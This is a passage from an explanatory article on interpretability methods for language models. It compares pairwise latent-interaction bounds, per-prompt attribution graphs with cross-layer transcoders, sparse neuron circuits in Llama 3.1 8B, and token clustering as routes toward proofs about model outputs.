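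Gross told Filan that he plans to start with pairs everywhere and use the interaction metric to find where pairs fail. The proof would then check triples or groups of four only there, and each addition would lengthen the proof. *Interactions between crosscoder features* sketches a version that picks several dominant latents per neuron and calculates their interactions in more detail. With two dominant latents, it could cover the sine and cosine in modular addition. An exact calculation takes exponentially more work as the number of dominant latents grows, so it is practical only if each neuron has just a few.

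### One explanation per prompt

Ameisen and colleagues introduced attribution graphs, which avoid most interactions by explaining only one prompt at a time. The method replaces the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the crosscoder. The transcoder's latents each read from one layer and help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The method then holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values on that prompt, which makes the direct effect of one latent on another's score linear. The graph can therefore show how much each active latent contributes to every later one and to the output.

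A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. An average of 88 latents were active per token in an 18-layer model, and 235 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most of these latents have little influence on any particular output, so the researchers prune the graph. The table shows the results for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. Completeness is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes, weighted by influence, that the graph accounts for. Nodes include tokens and outputs as well as latents.

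| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Other studies also find that a few dozen to a few hundred units account for most of an output. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups the latents in attribution graphs, typically into 30 to 50 named groups. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 ordinary MLP neurons reproduced the model's preferences almost perfectly when they set all the other neurons to their average values.

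Earlier work had suggested that explaining a behaviour takes far fewer latents than neurons. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), about 100 latents explained most of the same behaviour in Pythia-70M, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by measuring neurons inside the MLP layers instead of the layers' outputs, and by ranking them with a better method. A proof that adds up the effects of a few units may therefore not need an SAE.

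These counts are more useful for a proof based on pairs than for one based on patterns, because a hundred relevant latents have 4,950 pairs but $2^{100}$ possible on-off combinations. But none of these studies proves that the remaining units can't change the output. Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model on its own gave the same top answer as the 18-layer model on only half of a set of test prompts. For single prompts, they add a correction that makes the outputs match exactly, but the two models can still respond differently to changes. These differences grew from layer to layer, as the error in the crosscoder proof does.

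A separate graph for each prompt also makes each prompt its own case, and building the graph takes more work than running the model. Using graphs would save work only if one graph covered many prompts. This happened to some extent in the verb experiments, where Arora and colleagues selected neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others, but the sentences all followed a few fixed templates. On more varied text, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all of them.

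A proof could sort similar tokens into clusters and bound the interactions separately in each, as a middle option between one set of bounds for the whole dataset and one explanation per prompt. *Interactions between crosscoder features* names clustering as one of the more promising ways to tighten its bounds. Within a cluster, the same latents could dominate the same neurons, and the range of strengths would be narrower. Active patterns are one way to define the clusters, but each cluster needs its own error calculation.
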